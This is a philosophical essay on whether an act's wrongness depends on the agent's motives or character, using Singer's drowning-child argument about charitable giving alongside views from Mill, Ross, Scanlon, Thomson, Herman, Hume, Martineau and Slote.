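# Do motives and character decide whether an act is wrong? The case of the drowning child and charitable giving

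## What is the drowning-child comparison, and what exactly is being judged?

The drowning-child comparison is an argument about what people with money to spare owe to strangers who are dying of poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer introduced it in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. She can wade in and pull the child out, but her clothes will get muddy. Nearly everyone agrees that walking on would be wrong. Singer held that people in rich countries also do wrong when they spend money on things they do not need, if the same money could keep someone alive far away.

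Singer was writing in November 1971 about East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but total aid was about £65 million. Most people in Britain or Australia thought of giving to the relief fund as charity, which was generous to do but not wrong to omit. Singer thought they had drawn the line between charity and duty in the wrong place.

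### The argument and its two principles

Singer argued in running prose and left some steps unstated. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it.
3. By giving to relief funds, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death, and what they would give up is not comparably important.
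4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Many critics deny step 3, but most attack step 2, for which Singer gave a strong and a weak principle. The version above is the strong one. Under it, a sacrifice is of comparable importance if it involves causing something else just as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a good of similar weight. The weak principle, which he called "moderate", applies to preventing something *very* bad, and it doesn't require a person to act if she would have to give up anything "morally significant".

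Suppose a mother could pay for her daughter's music lessons or give the money to famine relief. The lessons matter, but less than a life, so the strong principle requires her to give the money away, while the weak one allows her to keep it. Applied fully, the strong principle requires giving until another pound would cause the giver and her dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them living much like the refugees. Singer believed the strong principle, but he also put forward the weak one because he thought nobody could sensibly deny it and because it was enough to condemn buying new clothes just to look well dressed.

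The 1972 paper uses the pond to illustrate the weak principle. A child's death is very bad and muddy clothes are insignificant, so one ought to wade in. The example also gives people a reason to believe the principle. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the paper, use it to argue against the view that our only duty is to do no harm. The passer-by did not push the child in, and the child is no worse off than if the passer-by had stayed at home. If doing no harm were our only duty, she could sit down and watch. Most people find that obscene, though a few philosophers, including Terrance Tomkow, deny that there is any duty to rescue. Chappell and Meissner also use the pond to test whether something is trivial. Someone who thinks designer clothes are part of who she is can ask herself whether she would let a child die to keep them.

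One rescue cannot settle how far the principle reaches, and Singer argued separately that neither distance nor the number of other possible helpers makes a difference. On distance, he appealed to impartiality and noted that relief workers on the spot can direct aid almost as well as a neighbour could. On numbers, he accepted that if £5 from everyone would be enough, and everyone were giving it, nobody would need to give more. But not everyone gives £5, so a larger gift prevents more suffering.

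In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) described how he put the case to students. They all agreed that they would have to save the child, even if it meant missing a class. Almost nobody changed their answer when he added other passers-by who did nothing, and then moved the child to another country. He told them that we are all in the position of the person at the pond. This version argues by comparing cases, changing one feature at a time, so a critic can answer it by finding a moral difference that Singer left out. That would not fully answer the 1972 version, because the critic would still have to say which premise is false.

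### Must the help be a donation?

*Rethinking Singer* (Luczak 2025) makes a more basic objection. It argues that none of the versions of the argument that Singer has published over fifty years validly shows that we must donate to aid agencies. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Donating is only one way to prevent deaths from poverty. A person could also volunteer, help directly, give blood or bone marrow, or campaign for better trade policy. Singer's premises could all be true of someone who already helps in one of these ways, and she would still do no wrong by keeping her money. One version, in Singer's book *Practical Ethics*, is valid once it includes the fact that extreme poverty exists, but it concludes only that we ought to prevent some of it.

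Luczak considers repairing the argument by adding that we ought to help in the most effective way and that certain aid agencies are the most effective. A duty to donate then does seem to follow. But he rejects the addition because it seems to him to draw on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does most for well-being overall. The argument would then no longer rest on common sense. It would also require someone who has devoted her life to fighting for fairer institutions to drop that work whenever a donation would relieve more suffering. He concludes that we have a duty to help and that donating is one way of meeting it.

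He is right about the logic, but the comparison is easy to correct. The duty at the pond is also to get the child out, whether by wading in or by using a rope. Chappell and Meissner had already drawn a narrower conclusion, that we ought to donate *rather than* make trivial purchases, which leaves room for a third option better than either. The fair counterpart to the person who walks past the pond is therefore someone, here called the non-donor, who could easily help but buys a coat she does not need and does not help in any other way. Luczak's own conclusion is that she fails in a duty.

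### The reply from character

Many people understand the argument but still feel that the comparison slanders them. They object that anyone who could let a child drown in front of him to save his shoes must be callous, while the ordinary person who doesn't donate is kind to the people around her and would go into the pond without stopping to think. They conclude that the two are not morally alike, so Singer cannot use the first case to judge the second.

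Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, state the worry as a short argument: letting the child drown would be monstrous, and saving a stranger by donating is relevantly similar, so not donating is monstrous. They call that conclusion "entirely incredible", but think one can reject it and still accept what Singer said about the act.

The 1972 premises concern how bad the deaths are, whether we can prevent them and what we would have to sacrifice to do so. None is about the agent's feelings or character, so they are exactly as plausible when the non-donor is warm-hearted. To get from "she is not callous" to "she does nothing wrong", the reply therefore needs the further claim that the wrongness of an act depends, at least in part, on the motives or character of the person who does it.

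People who retell the argument often don't separate judging the act from judging the agent. In the New Books Network's summary of *Death in a Shallow Pond*, a 2025 book by David Edmonds, Singer calls the failure to give "morally reprehensible", a term that can describe people as well as acts. Singer's main word in 1972 was "ought", and he explained in a footnote that he meant no more than that by "obligation". But he was not entirely careful himself, because he also brought in shame and condemnation, which apply to people. He complained that people feel no shame or guilt about buying a new car instead of giving, and that nobody condemns them for it.

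### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose a man sees the child, thinks of his shoes and walks on. We can ask four things about him:

- Was it wrong to walk on?
- Is he to blame for it?
- What does it show about his character?
- If he had gone in instead, would he have deserved credit?

The question of wrongness is about the acts open to him. An act is permissible if it is not wrong, and obligatory if every alternative to it is wrong. If rescuing the child was obligatory, anything he did instead in those two minutes would have been wrong, however he felt about it.

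A person can act wrongly without deserving blame, because he may have an excuse. Suppose the man who walks past the drowning child has just learned by phone that his wife is dead, and doesn't take in the splashing. One can think he ought to have stopped and still not have the heart to blame him. Character differs from both wrongness and blame because it consists of lasting dispositions to care, notice, feel and act. A man might deserve blame for behaving contemptibly once, even though his previous thirty years of decency give a truer picture of him.

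Moral worth is philosophers' term for the credit a person can earn by doing the right thing. Audi (2023), in *Moral Worth*, gives the example of a person who pays a debt purely for fear of reprisal. He meets his obligation but earns no credit. Philosophers disagree about what does earn credit. Tal and Tierney, in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe one camp that gives it only to people who act because the act is right, and another that gives it to people who act on whatever makes the act right. A rescuer who thinks "this is my duty" meets the first camp's condition, and one who thinks only "that child is going to die" meets the second's. Tal and Tierney argue that wrong acts have a negative counterpart to moral worth, and that both camps have neglected it.

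People most easily confuse wrongness with blame when they use the word "obligation". Richard Chappell's blog post *Singer's Pond and Quality of Will* (2012) plausibly suggests that, on perhaps the most natural reading of the word, breaking an obligation without an excuse just means being blameworthy. A non-donor who is told she is "obliged" to give therefore hears an accusation, and she defends her character, although Singer's premises were about her options.

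### Motive and intention

Two people, on separate occasions, pull a drowning child out of the pond. One recognises the child as a rich family's and hopes for a reward. The other cannot bear to let the child die. An intention is what someone aims to bring about by acting, either as a goal or as a means to one. Both rescuers intend to save the child, though this is a means for the first and the goal for the second. But they have different motives, meaning the desires, concerns or reasons that move them to act.

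In *Motive and Rightness* (2011), Steven Sverdlik defines a motive more strictly, as the agent's "ultimate desire" that explains the act. Pendergraft, reviewing the book, gives the example of drinking coffee because he wants to be alert in the afternoon. His motive is the desire to be alert, since he wants the coffee only for that purpose.

The distinction between motive and intention can be hard to draw, since a person moved by money also aims to get it. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill said that whoever saves another person from drowning does right, whether from duty or in the hope of pay. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected that a tyrant might save his enemy from the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that the tyrant differs in intention as well as motive, and that his rescue is only the first step of something far worse than leaving the man to drown. So it helps to ask what the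 rescuer plans to do to the person in the water. Someone who saves the child for a reward plans nothing for the child beyond getting them to safety.

Refusals are harder to sort out. The man who walks past the pond is usually trying to keep his shoes dry, and the non-donor wants a coat. She does not aim at anyone's death, and usually he doesn't either. Even their motives may match, if both simply like good clothes. So when people call him callous but not her, they must have something else in mind, namely how little he must have cared about the child to put his shoes first when the child was right in front of him. That is a fact about his character, or about how much concern his act expresses, which philosophers call quality of will. A defender of the reply needs to show that wrongness depends on facts like these, and showing that it depends on what people want will not be enough.

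### Three views of what wrongness depends on

*Total dependence* is the claim that the agent's motives or character entirely fix whether an act is right or wrong. Virtue theories that accept it are called agent-based. According to *partial dependence*, motives sometimes help to make an act right or wrong, alongside other facts. On the *acts-not-motives view*, motives bear on how we judge the agent and never on whether the act is permissible. Here is what each would say about the pond and the non-donor:

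| | Walking past the pond from callousness | Saving the child only for a reward | Not giving, without callousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dependence | Wrong, because of the callousness | Right only if wanting a reward is a good enough motive | Permissible, if what did move her is good enough |
| Partial dependence | Wrong because of the child's need and the small cost; callousness may add to the wrong | Right, unless greed can make even a rescue wrong | Undecided until we know whether motives count in this sort of case |
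| Acts-not-motives view | Wrong because of the child's need and the small cost | Right, though he earns little or no credit | Wrong if Singer's premises are true; her kindness can only lessen the blame |

Mill's remark about the paid rescuer plainly states the acts-not-motives view. Liezl van Zyl's *Book review* (2012) of Sverdlik, in the journal *Ethics*, lists the later British moral philosophers H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross alongside Mill as holding that motives never affect rightness. Cullity (2025) still draws this distinction in *Motives, Manners, Reasons and Consequences*, writing that someone who saves a child from a pond solely for a reward can meet an obligation but deserve no credit for it.

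Total dependence would provide most, but not all, of the support that the reply from character needs. Calling the non-donor "not callous" only identifies a fault she lacks, so someone who accepts total dependence still has to ask what did motivate her and whether that motive was good enough.

Sverdlik defends a modest form of partial dependence. He claims that at least one act would be permissible from one motive and wrong from another, because of that difference in motive. His example, as Pendergraft reports it, is refusing to shake someone's hand. A person may ordinarily decline a handshake, but declining it out of racism seems wrong. Someone can accept this and still think that leaving a child to drown is wrong whatever the motive. To use partial dependence against Singer, a critic would have to show that keeping one's money is more like declining the handshake than like walking past the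 pond.

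## Does a bad motive make an act wrong?

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill pairs the paid rescuer with a man who betrays a friend who trusts him. Mill says this man is guilty of a crime, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more. Mill was answering critics who thought utilitarianism set too high a standard because it required people always to act for the good of society. He replied that they had confused the rule of action with the motive for following it. He estimated that ninety-nine hundredths of what we do comes from motives other than duty, and saw nothing wrong with that if the act doesn't violate duty.

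He did not think this was peculiar to utilitarians. No known ethical standard, he wrote, makes an act good or bad because a good or a bad man does it. (Michael Slote's agent-based theory is a later exception.)

### Davies's tyrant

Davies argued that motive matters, using the example of a tyrant who saves his enemy from the sea only to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do. He defined the motive as the feeling that makes the agent will it. Mill argued that if a different motive would not change what the person does, it would not change the morality of the act, though it might greatly change our opinion of him. The tyrant's motive does change what he does, because he intends something different from an ordinary rescuer.

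Some of this is odd coming from a utilitarian, since we would expect a utilitarian to judge a rescue by its results. *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (Dancy 2000) discusses several ways of reading it. Still, it mostly works as an answer to Davies. The tyrant can leave the man in the water, pull him out and let him go, or pull him out and torture him. Letting him go is the best of these and torturing him is by far the worst, yet both begin with pulling him out. Nobody can say whether "the rescue" was right without knowing which course it belongs to, so Mill was entitled to count the torture as part of what the tyrant was doing.

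Mill's answer works less well if the tyrant has a stroke as soon as the man is on deck, and the man goes home unharmed. If morality depends entirely on what the tyrant willed, he acted atrociously in pulling the man out. Yet he ought to have pulled him out, because every decent course open to him started that way. It seems better to say that he did something he ought to have done, as a step towards something he had no right to do. Mill probably gave intention too large a role, but that doesn't help Davies, who wanted to show that the *motive* made the rescue wrong.

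To test the motive alone, we have to remove the planned torture from Davies's example. Suppose the tyrant hates his enemy just as much, but saves him because he thinks drowning is too quick and expects the man to be wretched in exile. He plans nothing further. His motive is as vile as before, but it is now very hard to believe that he did wrong by pulling the man out. The original example seems to have been persuasive because the tyrant was going to torture the man afterward.

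Davies also described a man who breaks a trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend who placed it in him. He asked whether a utilitarian must call this a crime, just as if the man had acted from the meanest motive. Mill could have treated this case the same way, though his footnote doesn't discuss it. If breaking the trust was justified, the danger to the friend justified it. A man who knew of the danger and broke the trust for money would be a scoundrel, but he too would have done what the friend's safety required.

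### Ross on summoning a motive

One man pays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit, and another pays in the hope that his creditor will lose the money in reckless speculation. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a lecture from the 1930s, W. D. Ross argued against the natural feeling that neither man has done what he ought, though he admitted its appeal.

Ross's best-known argument is that a duty must be something a person can do here and now, and we can't choose our motives that way. To act from love, a person must think that an act would do someone good, want their good, and act for that reason. But nobody can produce a belief or a desire by choosing to have it. We can cultivate motives over time, for instance by directing our attention or putting ourselves in better surroundings, but we can't, as Ross put it, "manufacture them at a moment's notice".

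Someone might reply that we have to act on a good motive only if we already have it. Ross imagined a person who wants to help A and also wants to injure B, where each wish calls for a different act. He certainly ought to help A. But he already has the good motive, so his duty can't be to have it, and helping A is his duty because it will do A good.

The case of the drowning child shows why the argument is appealing. A passer-by who feels nothing for the child can still wade in to save them. If his duty were to act out of compassion, he would first have to develop that feeling, and the child would drown in the meantime.

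Ross also argued that a duty to act from the sense of duty makes no sense. Suppose my whole duty is to do A from the sense that it is my duty to do A. Then I am supposed to be moved by the thought that my duty is simply to do A. According to the theory, that thought is false, because my duty is to do A from a certain motive. If we correct it, my duty becomes to do A from the sense that it is my duty to do A *from the sense that it is my duty to do A*. This longer statement ends with the same false thought, and so will every further correction.

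Another philosopher, L. A. Reid, denied that there was a regress. He thought the duty to do A and the duty to act from a sense of duty were on different levels, since one concerns an action and the other a state of mind. Ross answered that Reid had assumed the duty in dispute, and asked when anyone could face the choice Reid described. A person already moved by duty doesn't need to choose that motive, and a person not yet moved by it can't choose it on the spot.

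The regress rules out only a duty to act from the sense of duty. It does not rule out a duty to act from compassion, because a compassionate person can think about the child without thinking about duty. Ross took the sense of duty to be the highest motive, so he found it paradoxical that morality should demand a lesser motive but never that one. This won't persuade anyone who ranks compassion above the sense of duty, so against a duty of compassion he has to rely on the point about control.

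Ross also used a test case against the Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph, who held that a good motive sometimes makes an act right. Suppose I can do something that will please a great many people and slightly hurt one man I dislike, and I know I would do it partly from goodwill and partly from spite. Or I can do something that pleases those people much less and hurts nobody, and my motive will be pure. If motives helped to make acts right, I would have to weigh the purity of my motive against the pleasure these people would lose. Ross thought that nobody reasons like this, and that we just ask which act does others the most good on balance. He seems right, since it would be strange to give people less in order to keep one's own motives pure.

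Ross thought that a man who pays his debts and tells the truth all his life for purely selfish reasons has not done his whole duty, because he has neglected the duty to cultivate a better character. But he still does a duty each time he pays a debt, even if it earns him no moral worth.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon has an argument close to Ross's about control. He thinks questions of permissibility apply only to alternatives we can choose between, and we can't choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, objects that we also settle on the *means* to our ends by judging that there is enough reason to take them. If that kind of judgement isn't a choice, then we don't choose our actions either, and no action taken as a means could be impermissible. This is a good objection to Scanlon's wording, but Ross's version is harder to refute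 because it depends on how quickly we can change. People often do what they don't feel like doing, and can do it immediately, whereas starting to care takes time.

### Looking inward

Much of the recent debate is about intentions and grew out of the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, the doctrine allows us to cause harm for the sake of a proportionate good as long as we don't intend the harm as our means to it. The usual example is a pilot in a just war. Defenders of the doctrine think he may bomb a munitions factory even though he knows that children in the hospital next door will die, but he may not bomb the hospital to terrorise the enemy into surrender, even if the same number of children die.

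In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagined a pilot who asks us whether he may bomb a target that contains both a factory and a children's hospital. Under the doctrine of double effect, we would have to reply that it depends on what he would be intending. He may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson wrote. To learn what he may do, the pilot should be finding out about the factory, the hospital and the war, not searching his own mind.

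She then described Alfred, whose wife is dying and who wants her to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought he obviously may give it to her, since she needs it to live. She concluded that whether a person may do something does not depend on the intention with which he would do it. This contradicts Mill, who thought it depended entirely on intention.

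This rests on a broader claim about fault that also covers motives. A person can do wrong without being at fault, and can also be at fault without doing wrong, as Alfred would be. Thomson suspected that people miss this because they think morality is wholly about what makes a person good or bad. On that view, a person breaches morality only by doing something that marks them as, to that extent, a bad person. She called this a kind of "moral solipsism". A non-donor who is told she ought to give and replies that she isn't callous may be making this mistake.

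People sometimes have good reason to examine their motives before they act, because a motive such as anger can impair their judgment. Ross discussed a story in which Plato tells a slave who has misbehaved, "I should have punished you, if I had not been angry." Ross thought it more likely that Plato didn't trust his own judgment while he was angry than that he believed his anger would make the punishment wrong. If Plato did believe that, he was ignoring everything else that mattered, including what the slave deserved and what the punishment would do.

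Markoč's doctoral thesis, *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (2016), defends Thomson's conclusion but rejects her argument from the oddness of looking inward, and also the argument that we can't choose our intentions. He thinks the strongest evidence for the conclusion is that philosophers have offered many explanations of how a bad intention could make an act wrong, and none of them succeeds. That makes the conclusion more provisional than Thomson made it sound, because a single convincing case on the other side would overturn it.

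### Deciding what to do and judging how someone decided

In his paper for Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), Scanlon explains why so many people think, mistakenly in his view, that intentions and motives affect whether an act is permissible. He traces the mistake to two uses of a moral principle. We use a principle to decide what to do, by working out which facts count for and against an act. We can also use it afterwards to judge how someone decided, by asking whether she gave those facts the weight they deserved.

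Suppose I break a promise because I can make money by breaking it. Looking back, you could fairly say that I was wrong to treat my own profit as a good enough reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't break it, you would have reminded me that I had promised, not told me that I would be aiming at my own benefit. The promise makes the act wrong, and my greed explains why I ignored it. According to Scanlon, people correctly notice that the agent reasoned badly, then wrongly conclude that the bad reasoning made the act wrong.

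He later applied this to a rescue. *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes a man who saves someone's life so that the victim's estate will not go to an enemy. In the version that philosophers usually discuss, the victim is drowning. The rescuer acts from spite and isn't behaving as well as he should, but he shouldn't have let the victim drown instead. In a milder example from the notes, someone phones his ailing grandfather only to stop his mother nagging. He should call in a better spirit, but hanging up would be no improvement.

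Scanlon accepts that people's intentions sometimes affect what they may do. Suppose I am telling a close friend my plans for an election campaign, and she secretly means to run for the same post. It would be wrong for her to let me go on. The same is true if I am telling my troubles to a man who seems sympathetic but plans to use them in a comic novel. In both cases I'm talking only because I have a false belief about the listener, and the listener wrongs me by letting me continue under it. The listener's intention matters only because of a more basic requirement not to exploit that kind of mistake.

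This explains many cases. A drowning man doesn't accept help because he believes his rescuer is fond of him, so a spiteful rescuer isn't exploiting a mistake. A friend who visits you in hospital only to get into your will may well be exploiting your mistaken belief that they care about you.

### Doctors, gangsters and handshakes

In *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, Liao (2012) argues that the cases Thomson, Scanlon and Frances Kamm use to support this side contain confounding factors, which are other features of the story that might be producing our verdict. He argues that cases without these factors show that an intention sometimes does affect whether an act is permissible.

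Alfred's case has at least two complicating factors. The first is that he thinks the cure is poison, so our reaction to his intention gets mixed up with our reaction to his mistake. Given what he believes, he is about to poison his wife, and in one sense of "permissible" nobody may do that, whatever he intends by it. We can remove this factor by supposing that Alfred knows the drug is the cure and gives it to his wife only to spite her sister, who is hoping for an inheritance. He may clearly still give it to her. The second factor is harder to remove. Alfred's wife will die without the drug, and a need that great could outweigh almost anything, including a real moral objection to acting from spite. The same is true whenever someone saves a life from a bad motive. Such cases therefore show that a bad motive can't make it wrong to save a life, but not that a bad motive never makes an act wrong.

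So the defender of partial dependence should look for acts that nobody urgently needs. Lillehammer suggests deliberate humiliation. In his example, you entered a talent competition and the judges eliminated you in the first round. I tell your friends this in front of you, purely to humiliate you. What I say is true, and they would have found out anyway. He thinks my act is wrong because of my motive, and that we neither need nor want a deeper explanation.

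*Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007), a blog post on Scanlon's strategy, describes a general way of answering such cases, which is to remove the bad intention from the wrongful act, suppose that the agent is merely negligent, and see whether the act is still wrong. If you have good grounds to think your neighbour is trying to kill his wife, it is wrong to buy him poison, even if you wish her no harm. Similarly, if I tell the story about the talent competition only because I like getting a laugh and don't bother to think how you will feel, I still do wrong. This strategy doesn't work for Lillehammer's variation, in which you are so used to my bullying that you no longer mind it. Nothing I say hurts you, yet the attempt to humiliate you still seems wrong. This is a difficulty for Scanlon and Thomson but not for Mill, because humiliating you is what I am trying to do, which makes it an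 intention.

Discrimination is a better test of motive, as in Sverdlik's example of the racist who refuses a handshake. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon holds that racial discrimination is wrong because it expresses the insulting view that someone is inferior, and because such attitudes are so widely shared that their victims lose access to important goods and opportunities. Lillehammer replies that this doesn't explain the wrong in a single act. If someone makes you show your papers only because he enjoys the display of power, you could sensibly think that he wrongs you and that his reason is part of why.

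Sverdlik's case needs refining, because an open refusal to shake hands also insults the other person, and the insult might be all that makes it wrong. Suppose that half the guests at a party are avoiding handshakes because of a flu epidemic. One of them is a racist who would have refused to shake a black guest's hand anyway, but nobody notices. If he wronged that guest, his motive must have made the difference. If he didn't, then the ordinary racist refusal was wrong because of the message it sent. People will disagree about whether he did, and his case is certainly less clear than the open refusal. At best, it shows that motive can decide whether an act is wrong when very little else is at stake.

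The philosopher Barbara Herman makes a more ambitious case for motives. In an essay published in 2015 alongside one of Scanlon's, she rejects the assumption that motives are outside our control. They would be if they were just feelings such as sympathy and anger, but she regards a motive as the product of reasoning. Since we can reason as we should, she argues, we can have an obligation to do so. This directly answers Ross, who thought of a motive as a belief combined with a desire and denied that we can choose either.

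Herman's most persuasive example is an emergency room doctor who follows the rule of treating white patients first. On his shift, the patients with the worst injuries all happen to be white, so he treats the right people in the right order. But if a black patient had come in with worse injuries, the doctor would have made him wait. Herman thinks the doctor obviously acts wrongly. She also thinks a gangster who pays for his coffee acts wrongly in handing over the money. Scanlon reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case, in which a Mafioso pays for a meal because he feels like showing off, without a thought for what he owes his host. Scanlon holds that the Mafioso acts permissibly because he hands over the money.

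We can test such claims by asking what the person should have done instead. The gangster certainly shouldn't have kept the money. Herman can answer that the gangster should have reasoned differently, and paid because he owed the money. But it seems clearer to say that he had two obligations, to pay and to think about other people properly, and that he met only the first. Telling him that it was wrong to pay would suggest that he should have kept the money.

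The doctor is a harder case for the acts-not-motives view, because few people want to say that he did nothing wrong. But we can explain why he acted wrongly without appealing to his motive. He was running an emergency room on a rule that would have left badly injured black patients waiting. That put people at risk, and it was wrong even though no such patient came in, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if the road turns out to be empty. His colleagues should have stopped him from following the rule but let him keep treating his patient. The rule would matter just as much if he had no ill will towards anyone and was only obeying a bigoted hospital manager.

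Some philosophers would object that the discussion so far judges kinds of act rather than particular acts. Saemi (2009), in *Intention and permissibility*, describes Matthew Hanser's distinction between the two. Closing a door is a permissible kind of act, but a person who slams one beside a sleeping baby acts impermissibly in closing it. Hanser holds that whether someone *acts permissibly* depends on the reasons he acts on, and that those reasons must actually justify what he does. On this view, the doctor treated the right patients but still acted impermissibly in treating them. Saemi has some sympathy with this view but thinks it condemns too much. If a man sticks pins in a doll because he believes it will kill his enemy, Hanser's view implies that he acts impermissibly, although he has only damaged a doll. Any harmless act would be impermissible for someone with a bad enough reason, and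 so would Alfred's giving his wife the cure.

The best evidence that an act's wrongness partly depends on its motive comes from small, optional acts such as handshakes. Herman's larger claim, that the wrong reasoning can make it wrong to do what one owes, is much less convincing.

### What is left for motive when someone refuses to help

Scanlon describes a refusal to rescue that resembles the pond case. You are in mortal danger and I could easily save you, but I let you die because I want one less rival. He agrees that I act wrongly, and that you or your friends could later criticise me for putting my own interests above your life. But while I am deciding, the fact that you will die if I don't act should settle the matter, and my gain from your death is no reason to let you die. In another of his cases, the victim is out of sight. While driving home, I hear on the radio that a car carrying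 medicine has broken down on a road I could easily take, and that a patient somewhere will die if the medicine doesn't arrive. Scanlon thinks I should clearly go and restart the car, and his explanation doesn't mention how I feel about the patient.

Replacing the bad intention with negligence gives the same result at the pond. If the man has no callous preference for his shoes, but is listening to music, hears splashing and a scream, and can't be bothered to turn round, it is still wrong for him to walk on. His motive might even be attractive. A father who has promised his daughter that he will be in his seat when her concert starts might see the child in the water, think of his daughter's face if he comes in late, and hurry past. He does something terrible even though he acts from love.

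Someone who accepts partial dependence can agree with all of this, since the child's need and the small sacrifice required are enough to make it wrong to walk on. A bad motive might still make it worse. Many people would say that an uncle who walks past because he will inherit if the child dies does a greater wrong than the man with the shoes. Others would say that the two do the same wrong but the uncle is more to blame. The example doesn't show which view is right. The motives also matter in practice because they affect what each man is likely to do next. If the child reaches the bank and holds up a hand, the man with the shoes will probably take it, but the uncle may push the child back in. A bystander who knew about the inheritance would therefore have good reason to watch the uncle more closely.

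Motive might make more difference to whether an act is wrong when help is optional, and the dispute over motives is most serious when a life is also at stake. Suppose a house fire is so dangerous that nobody has to go in. A man who would have gone in for a white family stays outside because the family is black. Sverdlik's argument about the handshake suggests that he does wrong, and many people would agree. Thomson would presumably say that the danger entitles him to stay out whoever is inside, and that though he is a racist, he has done nothing impermissible.

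None of this is enough to support the reply from character, because Sverdlik and Herman argue that a *bad* motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, while Singer's critic has to show that not giving is permissible when the motive is innocent. Markoč observes that most people think good motives and intentions never make an impermissible act permissible, even though they disagree sharply about whether bad ones can make a permissible act wrong. He sees no reason why good and bad motives must be treated differently, but a critic who claims that a good motive can keep a refusal from being wrong will have to explain the case of the hurrying father.

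The critic could instead compare not giving to declining a handshake, which is permissible unless the motive is bad. But a handshake is optional because nobody has much of a claim to it, and Singer and his critics disagree about whether dying strangers have a claim on our spare money. The non-donor's kindness can't settle that disagreement, so she would first have to show that one of Singer's premises is false, for example because the gift would not prevent any deaths.

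Those who deny any duty to rescue, as Terrance Tomkow does, could add a claim about motives and treat the pond in the same way. Nobody would have to save the child, but walking past out of callousness would be wrong. The man with the shoes would then act wrongly and the warm-hearted non-donor would not, which is the result the reply from character is meant to give. But the father on his way to the concert would not act wrongly either.

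## Can right and wrong rest on motives alone?

If total dependence is true, nothing except motives or character makes an act right or wrong, so the father who hurries past the pond out of love may have done nothing wrong. Few philosophers have gone that far, but David Hume came close in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). When we praise actions, he wrote, "we regard only the motives that produced them". He held that the outward action has no merit, but that we treat it as a sign of what is in a person's mind because we can't look inside.

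Hume thought the same about blame. We blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. If we later learn that he had the good motive but something prevented him from acting on it, we take back the blame and think as well of him as if he had acted. Similarly, if a woman runs towards the drowning child and a locked gate stops her, we think as well of her as of a rescuer. But the reason she did nothing wrong is that she couldn't reach the child, and the same is true of a man who ran to the gate hoping for a reward. Hume's point holds for merit, but it doesn't follow that motives decide what is wrong.

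Hume's own example of a debt causes trouble for the view that right and wrong depend entirely on motives. He asked what natural motive a person has to repay a loan. Self-interest often favours keeping the money. Concern for the public is too remote to move most people, and kindness to the lender may give no motive if he is an enemy, or a miser who will never spend the money. Yet the borrower still owes it. Hume concluded that justice depends on human conventions, and so at least admitted that what a borrower owes doesn't vary with his feelings about the lender. He also remarked in passing that a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he doesn't need with people in want, although he thought our sense of duty normally puts our own children ahead of strangers.

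### Ranking the motives

James Martineau, a Victorian minister and philosopher, judged actions by comparing motives. His rule, quoted in The Spectator's 1885 review of his book, was that an action is right if it follows a higher motive when a lower one is also present, and wrong if it follows the lower. He sorted motives into thirteen ranks, from lowest to highest. Vindictiveness is in the first, love of ease in the second and love of gain in the fifth. Parental affection is in the eleventh, compassion in the twelfth and reverence in the thirteenth.

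The table gives sensible answers for many people at the pond. A man who feels for the child but walks on because wading is unpleasant does wrong, because he acts on a motive of the second rank over a higher one of the twelfth. The father on his way to the concert also does wrong, though his motive is only one rank below compassion. But Martineau held that we call an action wrong only when someone consciously chooses the worse of two competing motives. A man who feels no compassion has no higher motive to override, so under this rule he does no wrong by keeping his shoes dry, even though he is the most callous person there.

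Martineau didn't think motives settled everything about conduct. He discussed a religious persecutor who pities the heretic but has more pity for the people the heretic might lead to damnation. In Martineau's view, this man follows the higher motive, and his act is wrong as a blunder, not as a sin. We still have to compare consequences to work out which act is fitting.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, doubted that thoughtful people could agree on such a table. Some rank the love of fame among the noblest motives, while others find it degrading. Motives also come mixed. Pity may incline an injured man to spare his attacker, while a regard for justice and a desire for revenge together incline him to punish. If pity ranks above revenge but below justice, he can't tell from the table what to do, and he can't measure how much of each motive he feels. He also can't easily get rid of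 the desire for revenge. Sidgwick thought we can often suppress a motive by refusing to act on it, but probably not while doing what it prompts.

Sidgwick also objected that Martineau's ranking of motives ignores circumstances. A ship's captain, in fog near a dangerous shore, is too lazy to slow down and take soundings. In Martineau's terms, his fault is putting love of ease above fear. Sidgwick replied that we condemn the captain because a wreck matters so much more than his comfort, and that we would judge him differently if there were nothing to fear. He thought that in serious cases people end up comparing the effects of what they might do.

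Sidgwick added that malice is the only motive people commonly think bad in itself, and that they make an exception even to this for righteous anger. Hardly anyone who leaves a child to drown in a pond wants the child dead, so we can condemn such people by their motives only if we count the lack of a good motive as a bad one.

### Slote's criterion

The American philosopher Michael Slote's *Morals from Motives* (2001) is the best-known modern defence of the view that right and wrong depend entirely on motives. Doviak quotes Slote's criterion in *A New Form of Agent-Based Virtue Ethics* (2010). Under this criterion, an act is morally acceptable if and only if it comes from "good or virtuous motivation involving benevolence or caring" about other people's well-being or, failing that, does not come from a "bad or inferior" motive such as malice or "indifference to humanity".

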